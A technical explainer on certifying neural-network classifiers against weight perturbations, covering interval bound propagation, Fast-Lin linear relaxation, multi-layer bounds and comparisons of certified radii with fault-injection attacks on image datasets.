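# Certified robustness to weight perturbations: how the guarantees work and what they cost to compute

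## What does it mean to certify a prediction against changes in the weights?

A trained neural network is certifiably robust to weight perturbations at a particular input, up to a stated size of change, if a proof exists that no change of that size or smaller in its weights alters the class it predicts for that input. The weights are the numbers set by training, but they can change afterwards. Rounding to fewer bits shifts them, and so do hardware faults and attackers who flip bits in memory, the threat that *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) addresses. Retraining on altered data also changes the weights, and *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) computes a set of possible weights for this case.

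Researchers first built tools to prove that small changes to an input, such as a few altered pixels, cannot change a classification. *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations* (Weng, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) then extended the question to changes in the weights. Two later works start from the same kind of perturbation. *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) derives a closed formula for the damage, and *ModelStar* (Zubair, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) tracks the whole set of outputs that the altered weights can produce.

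### The network and its margin

A feed-forward network passes an input vector x through a sequence of layers. Layer k multiplies the output of the layer before it by a weight matrix Wₖ, adds a bias vector bₖ and applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry of the result:

zₖ = ReLU(Wₖ zₖ₋₁ + bₖ), with z₀ = x.

ReLU (rectified linear unit) returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. The last layer usually omits ReLU and outputs the logits, one raw score for each class. The classifier predicts the class with the highest logit. Many classifiers also convert the logits into probabilities, but that step preserves their order, so Weng and colleagues leave it out of the analysis.

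The margin is the logit of a chosen reference class minus the highest other logit. The model predicts the reference class as long as the margin is positive.

A small example network illustrates these quantities. It has no biases, its input is the number 1, and its first weight is 2. The first unit therefore receives 2, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Two units in the second layer multiply this value by 1 and by 0.5, giving 2 and 1, which ReLU also leaves unchanged. A third layer, whose weights are never perturbed, outputs the 2 as the logit of class A and the 1 as the logit of class B. The prediction is A, and the margin is 1.

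### The problem to solve

Weng and colleagues let every weight move by at most ε from its trained value. The perturbation set B(W, ε) contains every network whose weights Ŵ satisfy

|Ŵₖ[i, j] − Wₖ[i, j]| ≤ ε for every layer k and every entry (i, j).

All the weights may move at once, independently and in either direction. The biases stay fixed in the basic version, though the analysis extends to them and to a separate ε for each layer. Certifying the network at input x then means solving

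minimise f_c(Ŵ) − max_{j≠c} f_j(Ŵ) over all Ŵ in B(W, ε),

where f_j is the logit of class j at x and c is the reference class. The expression is the margin of the altered network. If its minimum is positive, no weight setting in the set lets another class catch up, and the prediction has its certificate. A minimum of zero does not suffice, because it allows a tie, and Zubair and colleagues count ties among the unsafe outputs.

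Raising ε adds weight settings to the set and removes none, so the minimum can only fall or stay the same. The minimum is therefore positive for every ε below some threshold. This threshold is the network's true tolerance at that input, the size of the smallest weight change that overturns the prediction or, in the limiting case, produces a tie.

For the example network, the problem can easily be solved by hand. Suppose first that only the first weight changes, and call its new value w. The logits become ReLU(w) and 0.5 · ReLU(w), so the margin is half of ReLU(w). Within the set, the margin is smallest at w = 2 − ε, where it equals (2 − ε)/2. It reaches zero at ε = 2, so the true tolerance is 2. The first weight can lose almost all of its value without changing the prediction, because it scales both logits together and A's score stays twice B's.

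The picture changes if the weights of the second layer move as well. The worst case combines w = 2 − ε with a weight of 1 − ε for A and 0.5 + ε for B, and for ε up to 0.25 the smallest margin is

(2 − ε) · (0.5 − 2ε).

This reaches zero at ε = 0.25, where both second-layer weights equal 0.75 and the two classes tie, so the true tolerance has dropped from 2 to 0.25. The drop comes entirely from the second layer, because the first weight stays positive at such small ε and cannot reverse the order of the classes. Perturbing the first weight can still reduce the margin. At ε = 0.1 the smallest margin is 1.9 × 0.3 = 0.57, whereas it would be 0.6 if the first weight stayed at 2.

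A certificate covers a single input, but certificates for different inputs at the same ε hold simultaneously. If 90 of 100 test images are certified, any weight change of size at most ε leaves the network's predictions on all 90 unchanged, even if the most harmful change differs from image to image.

### A stable prediction may still be wrong

Weng and colleagues take the true label as the reference class c. An image that the trained network already misclassifies can therefore never receive a certificate, because its margin is negative at the trained weights, which belong to the perturbation set for every ε. Other work on robustness requires only consistency. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), which studies the verification of deployed networks, requires that nearby inputs receive the same label as the original input, whatever that label is.

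Under the consistency reading, a network can have a certificate for a wrong prediction. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certificates for changed inputs bound the distance to the nearest change of class but give no evidence that the current class is right. Their example is a classifier that returns the same class for every input, which earns a certificate at every point but has low accuracy. The argument doesn't depend on inputs being what changes, so it applies to weights too. Zubair and colleagues avoid the problem in their image tests by using only images that the unaltered network classifies correctly, so a certificate there means that the prediction is both right and stable.

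### How changed weights differ from changed inputs

In the input problem, the weights stay fixed and the input varies within a small neighbourhood. The example network also tolerates some change in its input. For a positive input x, its logits are 2x and x, so the margin is x and the prediction stays the same until the input falls from 1 to 0.

When the weights change, the input stays fixed. Weng and colleagues stress that they measure the effect on natural, unaltered examples. Every layer before the first altered one therefore produces a known vector, so bounding starts at the first altered layer.

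When weights can change, uncertainty can enter at every layer. An uncertain input enters only once, and each layer then multiplies it by known constants. An uncertain weight multiplies the output of the previous layer, which may itself be uncertain because earlier weights have changed. In the example network, the logit of A is w times A's second-layer weight, which is linear for positive w if only w changes, but a product of two unknowns if both weights change. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, identifies this product as the decisive difference between verifying against input changes and verifying against weight changes, and proves that it makes exact verification harder even in networks with no nonlinear units.

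Weight perturbations also involve far more uncertain numbers than input perturbations. One network that Zubair and colleagues test reads 28-by-28-pixel images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. An input perturbation can change 784 numbers, one per pixel. The first layer has 802,816 weights, and all six layers together have 1,591,808, or about 2,000 per pixel. Because each unit in the first layer sums 784 products of a weight and a pixel, many tiny weight changes that all push the sum in the same direction can produce a large shift.

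### Certificates and attacks

The true tolerance is rarely available for a network of realistic size. What researchers can compute are limits on either side of it.

A certificate gives a lower limit on how much the weights can change without changing the prediction. If a method proves that the margin stays positive for ε = 0.01, the true tolerance is at least 0.01. The largest ε for which a method succeeds is its certified radius, and a better method may reach a larger radius on the same network and input.

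An attack gives an upper limit on the tolerance, because one harmful weight change of size ε shows that the tolerance is no greater than ε. Tsai and colleagues use an attack called weight PGD (projected gradient descent), which starts from the trained weights and computes how changing each one affects the loss, the training measure of error. It then moves every weight a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss and clips any weight that is more than ε from its trained value back to that limit. In their main experiments, the attack repeats this process for 200 steps.

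A failed attack does not prove that a prediction is robust, since a different search might have succeeded. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, give an example with altered inputs. A gradient search with 200 steps and 10 random restarts failed to make a network misclassify an image of an eight, but an exhaustive search within the same limits found a version that the network classified as a two. Even a successful attack may overestimate the tolerance. In the example network, an attacker who lowers only A's second-layer weight must change it by 0.5 to reach a tie. This is twice the true tolerance, because raising B's weight at the same time halves the change required.

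Weng and colleagues report both a certified bound and the size of an existing attack for a ten-layer network trained on MNIST. For the last layer, the certified bound is 0.0083, and the attack changed weights by up to 0.073, roughly nine times as much. The comparison is loose because the attack is designed to misclassify chosen images while leaving the classification of others intact, which is harder than overturning one prediction. A smaller change would probably be enough for a single image.

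### Sound methods and complete methods

A verification method is sound if every certificate it issues is true, and complete if it always reaches a verdict. For input changes, a complete method must either produce an input that violates the requirement or prove that none exists (Soltanalian, 2026, *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*). By analogy, a complete method for weight changes must either produce a harmful weight setting from the perturbation set or prove that the set contains none.

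A certification method must be sound, meaning that it never issues a false certificate. Completeness is desirable but can require too much computation. According to *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026), the worst-case running time of a complete method for input changes grows exponentially with the number of ReLU units that might be either on or off. Practical methods therefore tend to give up completeness. They replace the set of outputs that the altered networks can produce with a larger set of simpler shape, and check whether this larger set contains any output in which another class ties or wins. If it contains none, the certificate is valid, because the real outputs all lie inside the larger set. If it does contain one, the result is inconclusive, because that output may be one that no permitted weight setting produces. Zubair and colleagues acknowledge that their own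 method has this limitation.

### Interval arithmetic with fixed weights

The simplest way to build such a larger set is to keep a lower and an upper bound for every unit and carry both forward through the network. Gowal and colleagues describe the rule for a layer whose own weights do not move. Let l and u be the vectors of lower and upper bounds on the layer's inputs. Their midpoint is μ = (u + l)/2 and their half-width is r = (u − l)/2. After multiplication by W and addition of b, the new midpoint and half-width are

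μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r,

where |W| is W with every entry made positive. The new bounds are μ′ − r′ and μ′ + r′. The absolute values appear because a negative weight swaps the two ends of an interval but still contributes its full width. ReLU never decreases as its argument grows, so it can simply act on each bound separately.

Suppose a unit computes 2p − 3q, with p between 0 and 1 and q between 1 and 2. The midpoints of p and q are 0.5 and 1.5, and both half-widths are 0.5. The value before ReLU then has midpoint 2(0.5) − 3(1.5) = −3.5 and half-width 2(0.5) + 3(0.5) = 2.5, so it lies between −6 and −1. ReLU maps both bounds to zero, so the unit outputs zero for every p and q in these ranges.

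The same rule can be applied to the example network when only the first weight moves, with ε = 1. The input is exactly 1, so the value reaching the first ReLU lies between 1 and 3, with midpoint 2 and half-width 1. The rule gives an interval from 1 to 3 for class A and from 0.5 to 1.5 for class B. Subtracting the highest value of B from the lowest value of A leaves −0.5, so the method cannot certify the prediction, even though the true smallest margin is 0.5.

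The loss occurs because A equals 1 only when the first weight is 1, while B equals 1.5 only when that weight is 3. Interval arithmetic keeps the two ranges but ignores that both depend on the same weight. For ε up to 2, its lower bound on the margin is (2 − ε) − (1 + ε/2) = 1 − 1.5ε, which is positive only when ε is below 2/3. The certified radius is a third of the true tolerance of 2, and closing that gap requires bounds that track how each logit depends on the altered weight.

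## How is a certificate computed when one layer changes?

Weng and colleagues bound each logit above and below by linear functions of the altered weights. They adapted this technique from Fast-Lin, a method that Weng, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) to certify predictions against altered inputs. The basic version of their weight-perturbation method allows only one layer's weights to change.

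### The outputs of the altered layer

Suppose that only layer N changes, and let a be the known vector that enters it. Unit r of that layer computes

y_r = Ŵ_r · a + b_r,

where Ŵ_r is row r of the altered weight matrix. Moving one weight by ε changes this sum by ε times the absolute value of the matching entry of a. In the worst case, every weight in the row pushes the sum in the same direction, so y_r can move from its trained value by at most

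ε‖a‖₁,

where the 1-norm ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of a. This half-width is the same for every unit in the layer, whatever its own weights are. If the entries of a sum to 200 and ε is 0.01, the half-width is 2, and a unit that receives 1 at the trained weights may receive anything from −1 to 3.

The intervals computed so far add no looseness to the bound, because each unit in layer N has its own row of weights and the units can therefore reach any combination of values within their intervals. The weight changes have exactly the same effect on the rest of the network as an arbitrary disturbance of up to ε‖a‖₁ in each entry of y. Since y is the input to the remaining layers, a method built for input perturbations carries over easily. Those layers must withstand a disturbance ‖a‖₁ times as large as the weight change.

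### Two lines around each ReLU

The method next carries the intervals through ReLU while preserving the dependence on the weights. Let l and u be the lower and upper bounds on the input to a ReLU unit. If l is at least zero, the unit always passes its input through unchanged, and if u is at most zero, it always outputs zero. In both cases ReLU is linear over the whole interval, so the method needs no approximation.

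A unit with l < 0 < u is unstable, because some permitted weights switch it on and others switch it off. Fast-Lin encloses such a unit between two parallel lines:

s·y ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ s·(y − l), with slope s = u/(u − l).

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU curve over the interval, and the lower line runs through the origin with the same slope. On the interval from −1 to 3, that slope is 3/4. At y = 1, the lower line gives 0.75 and the upper line gives 1.5, while the true output is 1. At y = −1, the lower line gives −0.75, a value ReLU never outputs.

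The vertical gap between the lines is u|l|/(u − l), or 0.75 here. It can grow faster than the interval. Doubling the half-width gives an interval from −3 to 5 and raises the gap to 1.875, which is 2.5 times as large.

The lower line doesn't have to be parallel to the upper one, since any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 stays below ReLU. In the Fast-Lin paper, Weng and colleagues say they chose parallel lines for speed, because the upper and lower bounds then share a common term. The later method CROWN allows the two slopes to differ (*Fast Training of Provably Robust Neural Networks by SingleProp*, 2021).

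### Composing the lines backwards

The method now works backward from the output to the altered layer. The logit of the reference class c minus the logit of another class j is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs, plus a constant. To bound this sum from below, the method replaces each hidden output with its lower line if its coefficient is positive and with its upper line if its coefficient is negative, because multiplying an overestimate by a negative coefficient gives an underestimate.

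The result is linear in the values that enter the last hidden layer's ReLU units. Those values are themselves weighted sums of the outputs one layer further back, so the method substitutes them and chooses lines again, according to the signs of the new coefficients. It repeats this until it reaches layer N, where it arrives at

f_c(Ŵ) − f_j(Ŵ) ≥ Σ_r ω_r (Ŵ_r · a) + d.

The coefficient ω_r combines the weights and slopes on the paths from unit r to the output, and d collects the biases and the lines' offsets. For a given ε, the altered weights Ŵ_r are the only unknowns on the right-hand side.

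The lines for a later layer depend on the bounds l and u for its units, so the method must compute these bounds first. It does this by treating that layer as the output layer and running the same backward calculation. It therefore works forwards from layer N, one layer at a time, with a backward calculation for each.

Weng and colleagues prove that, for every class, one linear function of the altered weights bounds the logit from below and another bounds it from above throughout the perturbation set. They add that the theorem extends to convolutional layers and the approach to activation functions other than ReLU.

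### The worst case of a linear function

Minimising a linear function over the perturbation set takes no search. Hölder's inequality says that the product of two vectors is never larger in size than the largest entry of one times the 1-norm of the other. A change of at most ε in each weight of row r can therefore lower the bound by at most ε|ω_r|‖a‖₁. Adding up the rows gives

smallest value = Σ_r ω_r (W_r · a) + d − ε‖ω‖₁‖a‖₁,

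where W_r is the trained row. An actual weight setting attains this minimum of the linear function: each weight moves by ε in the direction that lowers the sum. If the minimum is positive, class j cannot catch up with class c. The prediction has its certificate once this holds for every other class, which means nine comparisons for a network that recognises ten digits.

The theorem also covers other ways of measuring the change in a row. If ε limits the p-norm of the change, the formula uses the q-norm of a instead of its 1-norm, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. For example, if ε limits the Euclidean length of the change in each row, the formula uses the Euclidean length of a.

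### Finding the largest ε

The formula can't be solved directly for ε, because ε also determines the intervals and, through them, the slopes, the coefficients ω and the constant d. Weng and colleagues therefore find the largest certifiable ε by bisection. They start with a range of candidates, test the midpoint, and keep the upper half if the test succeeds and the lower half if it fails. Each test repeats the whole calculation with new intervals.

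On the example network, a search between 0 and 3 first tests 1.5, which succeeds. It then tests 2.25, which must fail because the true tolerance is 2, and next 1.875, which succeeds. After ten tests, the remaining range is about 0.003 wide, and its lower end is taken as the certified radius. This value is always safe because it is either zero or an ε that the method has certified.

According to Weng and colleagues, bisection works because the bounds loosen steadily as ε grows. The reported radius would be valid even if they did not, because a certificate at one ε covers all smaller values.

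### The example network

Suppose the first weight of the example network, w, varies between 2 − ε and 2 + ε, with ε below 2. The input is 1, so the first unit receives w, which stays positive. The second-layer units receive w and 0.5w, which are also positive, so every ReLU is stable and the lines coincide with the true outputs.

The margin is the output of the first second-layer unit minus that of the second. Substituting back one layer gives w − 0.5w = 0.5w. Its smallest value is (2 − ε)/2, which is positive for every ε below 2. Linear relaxation therefore certifies the true tolerance of 2, three times the radius of 2/3 that plain intervals certify. The radius is larger because linear relaxation subtracts the outputs while both are still multiples of w, so most of the variation cancels.

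That success depends on bounding the margin between c and j directly, as the calculation above does. In their 2020 paper, Weng and colleagues write the test with separate bounds for each class, so the lowest possible logit of c must exceed the highest possible logit of j. For the example network, these are 2 − ε and 1 + ε/2, and the test succeeds only for ε below 2/3, which loses everything that linear relaxation had gained. The Fast-Lin paper bounds the margin directly by replacing the last layer's weights with the difference between rows c and j. The same replacement doesn't help plain intervals on this network, because they lose the dependence one layer earlier.

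*Fast Training of Provably Robust Neural Networks by SingleProp* describes Fast-Lin's bounds as tighter than interval bounds because Fast-Lin keeps linear functions of the whole network as an intermediate step. This is true of the example network, but not in general. If an unstable unit has an interval from −1 to 3, as before, and its output adds to the margin, interval arithmetic correctly puts that output at zero or more, while Fast-Lin's lower line allows it to fall to −0.75. The interval bound is better in this case. Both bounds are sound, so a program can compute both and keep the higher.

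### Certified radii in ten-layer networks

Weng and colleagues tested the method on ten-layer, fully connected networks trained on four image collections: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles). They altered one of the last four layers at a time. They report each certified radius beside the largest change that the fault sneaking attack made to any weight in the same layer.

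| Data | Quantity | Layer 7 | Layer 8 | Layer 9 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Certified radius | 0.000002 | 0.000026 | 0.0003 | 0.0083 |
| MNIST | Largest change in attack | 0.042 | 0.048 | 0.052 | 0.073 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Certified radius | 0.000002 | 0.000024 | 0.00033 | 0.0117 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Largest change in attack | 0.025 | 0.0306 | 0.0351 | 0.11 |
| SVHN | Certified radius | 0.000004 | 0.000056 | 0.0008 | 0.035 |
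| SVHN | Largest change in attack | 0.023 | 0.027 | 0.036 | 0.102 |
| CIFAR-10 | Certified radius | 0.000004 | 0.00005 | 0.0007 | 0.027 |
| CIFAR-10 | Largest change in attack | 0.036 | 0.04 | 0.056 | 0.15 |

On MNIST, the certified radius shrinks by a factor of about 4,000 between layer 10 and layer 7, while the attack's largest change falls by less than half. The gap between the two therefore grows from a factor of 9 at layer 10 to a factor of 21,000 at layer 7. The other three datasets show the same pattern.

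### What the gap consists of

A gap between a certified radius and an attack can arise because the certificate is too cautious, because the attack changes more than it needs to, or both. At layer 10 the two causes can be separated. No ReLU follows the last layer, so the method approximates nothing. Each class also has its own row of weights, so separate bounds for two classes lose nothing either. The worst weight change lowers the logit of c by ε‖a‖₁ and raises that of its closest rival by the same amount. The true tolerance is therefore

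margin / (2‖a‖₁),

and the certified radius equals it. A margin of 5 with activations that sum to 300, for example, gives 5/600, or about 0.0083. The ninefold gap at layer 10 thus comes entirely from the attack.

Part of the overshoot arises because the attack must also keep the labels of other images intact. In addition, the attack minimises either the number of altered parameters or the Euclidean length of the whole change (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2019, *Fault Sneaking Attack*), whereas ε limits the largest change to any single weight. If 100 equally active units feed a logit, altering one weight by 0.1 shifts the logit as much as altering all 100 weights by 0.001. An attack that concentrates its changes in a few weights can therefore need a much larger ε, up to a hundred times larger in this example, than one that spreads them evenly.

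The attack also doesn't reliably find the minimum of the quantity it does target. Zhao and colleagues used it on a last layer with 2,010 parameters, ten of them biases, to misclassify a single image with no other labels to preserve. The attack altered 222 parameters. When they restricted it to biases, it altered only two. The first search could have changed the same two biases, so it missed a much smaller solution.

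At layer 7, the certificate must pass through three ReLU layers after the altered weights, and both the certificate and the attack's overshoot contribute to the gap. If the attack overshot the true tolerance by the same factor of nine, the tolerance would be near 0.005, more than 2,000 times the certified radius. The factor may differ at layer 7, but the calculation suggests how much of the gap there could be due to the certificate.

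Looseness builds up over layers because each set of lines depends on the bounds from earlier layers. Bounds that are too wide increase the gap between the lines and make some stable units appear unstable, which widens the bounds on the next layer. The Fast-Lin experiments with altered inputs show a similar effect. Weng and colleagues certified changes of up to 0.031 per pixel on average for a two-layer MNIST network and 0.022 for a three-layer network. The attack needed average changes of 0.129 and 0.148 respectively, so the deeper network was slightly harder to fool even though its certified radius was smaller.

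### Are shallower layers more vulnerable?

Weng and colleagues observe that the certified radius and the changes made by the fault sneaking attack are both smaller in layers closer to the input, and they conclude that shallower layers are more vulnerable to the attack. They also attribute the smaller radius to linear bounds that loosen as they pass through more layers. To the extent that this explanation is right, the decrease in radius comes from the method and isn't evidence about the network.

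The MNIST figures alone don't show whether layer 7 or layer 10 is more tolerant. The true tolerance at layer 10 is 0.0083. At layer 7 it is at least 0.000002 and at most 0.042, since the attack shows that changes of up to 0.042 can be harmful. That range includes values both above and below 0.0083.

Tests with a tighter method confirm that the certificates understate the tolerance of early layers. Zubair and colleagues compared ModelStar with their own implementation of the 2020 method on a six-layer MNIST network. They let every weight in the first layer move by 0.03% of the layer's weight range, the distance between its smallest and largest weight. ModelStar certified 189 of 200 images, while the older method certified 52. The older method therefore failed to certify at least 137 images whose predictions were safe. The two methods gave similar results for the last layer, which has no ReLU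 after it.

*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparable difference for the fourth layer of a network with the same layer sizes. With changes of 0.2% of the weight range, ModelStar certified 69 of 100 images and the older method certified 13. The results for the remaining images are inconclusive.

The number of weights also complicates the comparison, because a unit with more active inputs can shift more under the same ε. Zubair and colleagues found that layers with fewer weights generally withstood larger changes. But their fourth and fifth layers have 65,536 weights each, and ModelStar certified fewer images for the fourth. They attribute this to the additional ReLU layer that the bounds must pass through. The fourth layer may really tolerate less change, though, since layers of equal size can differ in sensitivity.

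Whether a layer counts as vulnerable also depends on how we measure the attacker's effort. Zhao and colleagues targeted the three fully connected layers of a convolutional MNIST network in turn, again for a single image. The attack altered 14,016 of 205,000 parameters in the first of these layers, 5,390 of 40,200 in the second and 222 of 2,010 in the last. An attacker who must flip each value in memory separately would choose the last layer, as Zhao and colleagues did in their later experiments. But the attack altered the smallest share of parameters in the first layer, at 7%, compared with 13% in the second and 11% in the last.

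Some independent evidence favours the conclusion of Weng and colleagues. Zubair and colleagues cite 2017 experiments in which Cheney and others added random noise to all the weights of one layer at a time and measured the loss of accuracy. The networks were more sensitive to noise in lower layers than in higher ones. This result doesn't depend on any bound, so loose approximation cannot explain it. But random changes partly cancel one another when a unit adds them up, whereas a certificate has to cover the case in which they all shift the sum in the same direction.

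## What happens when several layers change at once?

The single-layer method works because the input to the altered layer is known, so the layer's output is linear in the unknown weights. If an earlier layer also changes, that input is unknown too, and the output contains products of unknown weights and unknown activations.

In the example network, if the first weight and A's second-layer weight rise from 2 and 1 by η and δ, the logit of class A becomes

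(2 + η)(1 + δ) = 2 + η + 2δ + ηδ.

The last term makes the expression nonlinear. It is small here (0.01 if both changes are 0.1), but a certificate must cover it, and a wide layer has one such term for every weight. Weng and colleagues describe the weight changes as coupled across layers and fall back on intervals to handle this.

### Intervals for both factors

The interval arithmetic of the first section, known as interval bound propagation (IBP), assumed that a layer's own weights are fixed. For uncertain weights, it needs the range of a product vz in which the weight v lies between v_L and v_U and the activation z lies between z_L and z_U. If one factor stays fixed, the product is linear in the other, so its extremes lie at the corners of the rectangle that the two intervals form. ReLU outputs are never negative, so the sign of the weight's bound determines the corner:

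smallest vz = v_L z_L if v_L ≥ 0, otherwise v_L z_U

largest vz = v_U z_U if v_U ≥ 0, otherwise v_U z_L.

If a weight lies between −0.1 and 0.3 and an activation lies between 1 and 2, their product lies between −0.2 and 0.6. Adding these ranges over a unit's inputs, together with the bias, gives an interval for the input to its ReLU.

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) uses this interval product to bound the outputs of a network whose weights depend on training data that may have been altered. Its version also accepts intervals for the biases and the input.

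### The multi-layer formula of Weng and colleagues

The 2020 method uses a different form of the interval product. Suppose that layers S and N change, with S before N. Weng and colleagues first apply the single-layer method to layer S and treat layer N − 1 as the output. This gives an interval for every unit in layer N − 1. After ReLU, let μ be the vector of midpoints of these intervals and r the vector of their half-widths. Unit j of layer N then lies within

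W_j · μ + b_j ± (|W_j| · r + ε‖μ‖₁ + ε‖r‖₁).

The first term in the brackets is the effect of the uncertain activations at the trained weights. The second is the effect of the weight changes at the midpoints and has the same form as the half-width ε‖a‖₁ in the single-layer case. The third covers both kinds of change acting together. From layer N onwards, the method uses the interval rule for fixed weights. Weng and colleagues present the formula for two altered layers and a common ε.

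In their paper, the lower bound has a plus sign in front of ε‖μ‖₁. This must be a mistake, because in the example network at ε = 0.1, the plus sign would make the lowest value of A 2.09, which is above its trained value of 2.

This midpoint-radius form needs only ordinary matrix products and avoids choosing a corner for each weight, but it can be looser than the exact product. For example, if a weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and an activation between 1.9 and 2.1, their product lies between 1.71 and 2.31. It can rise 0.31 above the midpoint product of 2 but fall only 0.29 below it. The midpoint-radius form allows 0.31 in both directions, so its lower bound is 1.69 instead of 1.71.

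In general, one end of the interval is exact and the other is off by

2r · min(ε, |v|),

where v is now the trained weight and r the half-width of the activation. The error affects the lower end for positive weights and the upper end for negative ones. It vanishes if the activation is known exactly or the trained weight is zero. At worst, the interval is half as wide again as it should be. A weight and an activation that both lie between 0 and 2, for instance, have a product between 0 and 4, whereas the midpoint-radius form gives −2 to 4.

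### The example network with two altered layers

Suppose that the first weight w and both second-layer weights of the example network can each move by ε. The output of the first unit lies between 2 − ε and 2 + ε. The exact interval product gives

lowest A = (1 − ε)(2 − ε)

highest B = (0.5 + ε)(2 + ε).

The difference is 1 − 5.5ε, which is positive for ε below 2/11, or about 0.182. The midpoint-radius form lowers the bound on A to 2 − 3ε − ε² and doesn't change the bound on B, so the difference becomes 1 − 5.5ε − 2ε², which is positive only for ε below about 0.171. The true tolerance is 0.25.

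The second-layer weights cause none of the gap between 0.182 and 0.25. A's weight can fall to 1 − ε while B's rises to 0.5 + ε, so combining these two extremes is legitimate. The trouble is again the first weight, which equals 2 − ε in the bound on A and 2 + ε in the bound on B. Using 2 − ε in both would lower the bound on B by

2ε · (0.5 + ε),

and this is exactly the difference between the interval bound and the true smallest margin. When only the first weight changed, the same inconsistency cost 2ε · 0.5. The loss is now larger because B's weight, which multiplies the inconsistent values, can also rise.

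### Why the loss grows with depth

For a single unit, the exact interval product may give the exact range of possible values. At ε = 0.1, the interval for A runs from 1.71 to 2.31, and A can take every value in it. Intervals become wider than the true range when a later calculation combines several units that depend on the same uncertain activations. Each further layer then multiplies the excess width.

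A larger network shows how fast this can happen. Suppose every layer has 100 units, every bias is 1, and half of each unit's incoming weights are 0.1 and the other half −0.1. If every unit in one layer outputs 1, the weighted inputs to the next layer cancel and every unit there also outputs 1. Now let each weight change by up to 0.01, starting at a layer whose inputs are all 1. Each unit in that layer sums 100 altered weights, so its output lies between 0 and 2. In the next layer, a unit's upper bound is 1 + 50 × 0.11 × 2 = 12, which it reaches if its 50 positive weights rise to 0.11 and multiply activations of 2 while its negative weights multiply activations of 0.

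| Upper bound on each unit's output | First altered layer | One layer later | Two layers later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later weights fixed | 2 | 11 | 56 |
| All weights uncertain, exact product | 2 | 12 | 67 |
| All weights uncertain, midpoint-radius form | 2 | 13 | 79 |

The trained value is 1 throughout. Most of the growth in the upper bound occurs even if the later weights stay fixed, because each layer multiplies the bound by 5, the sum of a unit's positive weights. Uncertain weights raise this factor to 5.5 with the exact product and to 6 with the midpoint-radius form.

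Any one unit can reach 12, but a value of 67 in the next layer requires 50 units to reach 12 at once. If their positive weights connect to different units in the layer before, they need different activations from that layer, and no single weight setting produces them all. IBP computes its bound as if one did, and passes the inflated bound to the next layer.

The method of Weng and colleagues delays this loss by using linear relaxation through layer N − 1. The result depends on how many layers follow layer N. Their formula carries plain intervals through all of these later layers, even though the weights there are fixed. A program could instead apply Fast-Lin to those layers, treating the outputs of layer N as altered inputs. This wouldn't help the example network, where the intervals for A and B have already lost, at layer N, their shared dependence on the first weight.

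### Linear relaxation when the weights are intervals

Linear relaxation avoids the inconsistency by working backwards from the margin, but it needs the sign of each unit's coefficient to choose between the lower and upper lines. The coefficients are products of weights and slopes, so uncertain weights make the coefficients uncertain too. If a coefficient's interval spans zero, its sign is not fixed, and Sosnin and colleagues point out that the choice of which line to propagate is then undetermined.

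Neither line is safe on its own. The earlier unit, whose input lies between −1 and 3, outputs 1 at an input of 1, while the lower line gives 0.75 and the upper line gives 1.5. Suppose its coefficient lies between −0.1 and 0.3.

- If the coefficient is 0.3, the unit contributes 0.3 to the margin, but the upper line gives 0.45, which is too high for a lower bound.
- If the coefficient is −0.1, the unit contributes −0.1, but the lower line gives −0.075, which is also too high.

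One sound solution uses the fact that a ReLU output is never negative, so the contribution is at least −0.1 times the output, whatever the coefficient is. Because −0.1 is negative, the upper line applies.

Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, extended CROWN to uncertain weights by letting the coefficients themselves be intervals. *Abstract Gradient Training* restates the result as its Proposition 12. For each output f_j of a network with m layers, the lower bound has the form

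f_j ≥ min { Ω⁽⁰⁾x + Σₖ Ω⁽ᵏ⁾(b⁽ᵏ⁾ + Θ⁽ᵏ⁾) }, with k running from 1 to m.

Here Ω⁽⁰⁾ contains the coefficients of the network's input x, and Ω⁽ᵏ⁾ contains those of layer k's biases b⁽ᵏ⁾. Θ⁽ᵏ⁾ contains the offsets of the lines that bound the ReLUs. The minimum is over all values of the coefficients and biases within their intervals, and over x if the input is also uncertain. Interval arithmetic gives a closed-form lower limit for this minimum, so no search is needed. The upper bound has the same form with a maximum. Sosnin and colleagues note that Singh and others had already propagated linear bounds with interval parameters in 2019, so that certificates would hold despite floating-point rounding errors.

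On the example network, this approach certifies the full tolerance if it treats the margin as the output. It works backwards from the margin, where the coefficient of the first unit is A's second-layer weight minus B's. This coefficient lies between 0.5 − 2ε and 0.5 + 2ε. Multiplying it by the interval for the first weight gives a smallest margin of (0.5 − 2ε)(2 − ε), which is the true minimum for ε below 0.25. If the program bounds A and B separately, the certified radius falls back to 2/11.

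Interval coefficients can also give loose bounds, because several of them may depend on the same uncertain weight. Suppose a unit receives 3 − 2 = 1 and its output weight lies between 1 and 3. Forward intervals give the exact output range, from 1 to 3. The backward calculation gives the 3 a coefficient between 1 and 3 and the 2 a coefficient between −3 and −1. Treating these coefficients as independent widens the range to between 3 − 6 = −3 and 9 − 2 = 7. Forward intervals avoid this problem but lose the connection between activations, so a program can again compute both bounds and keep the tighter one.

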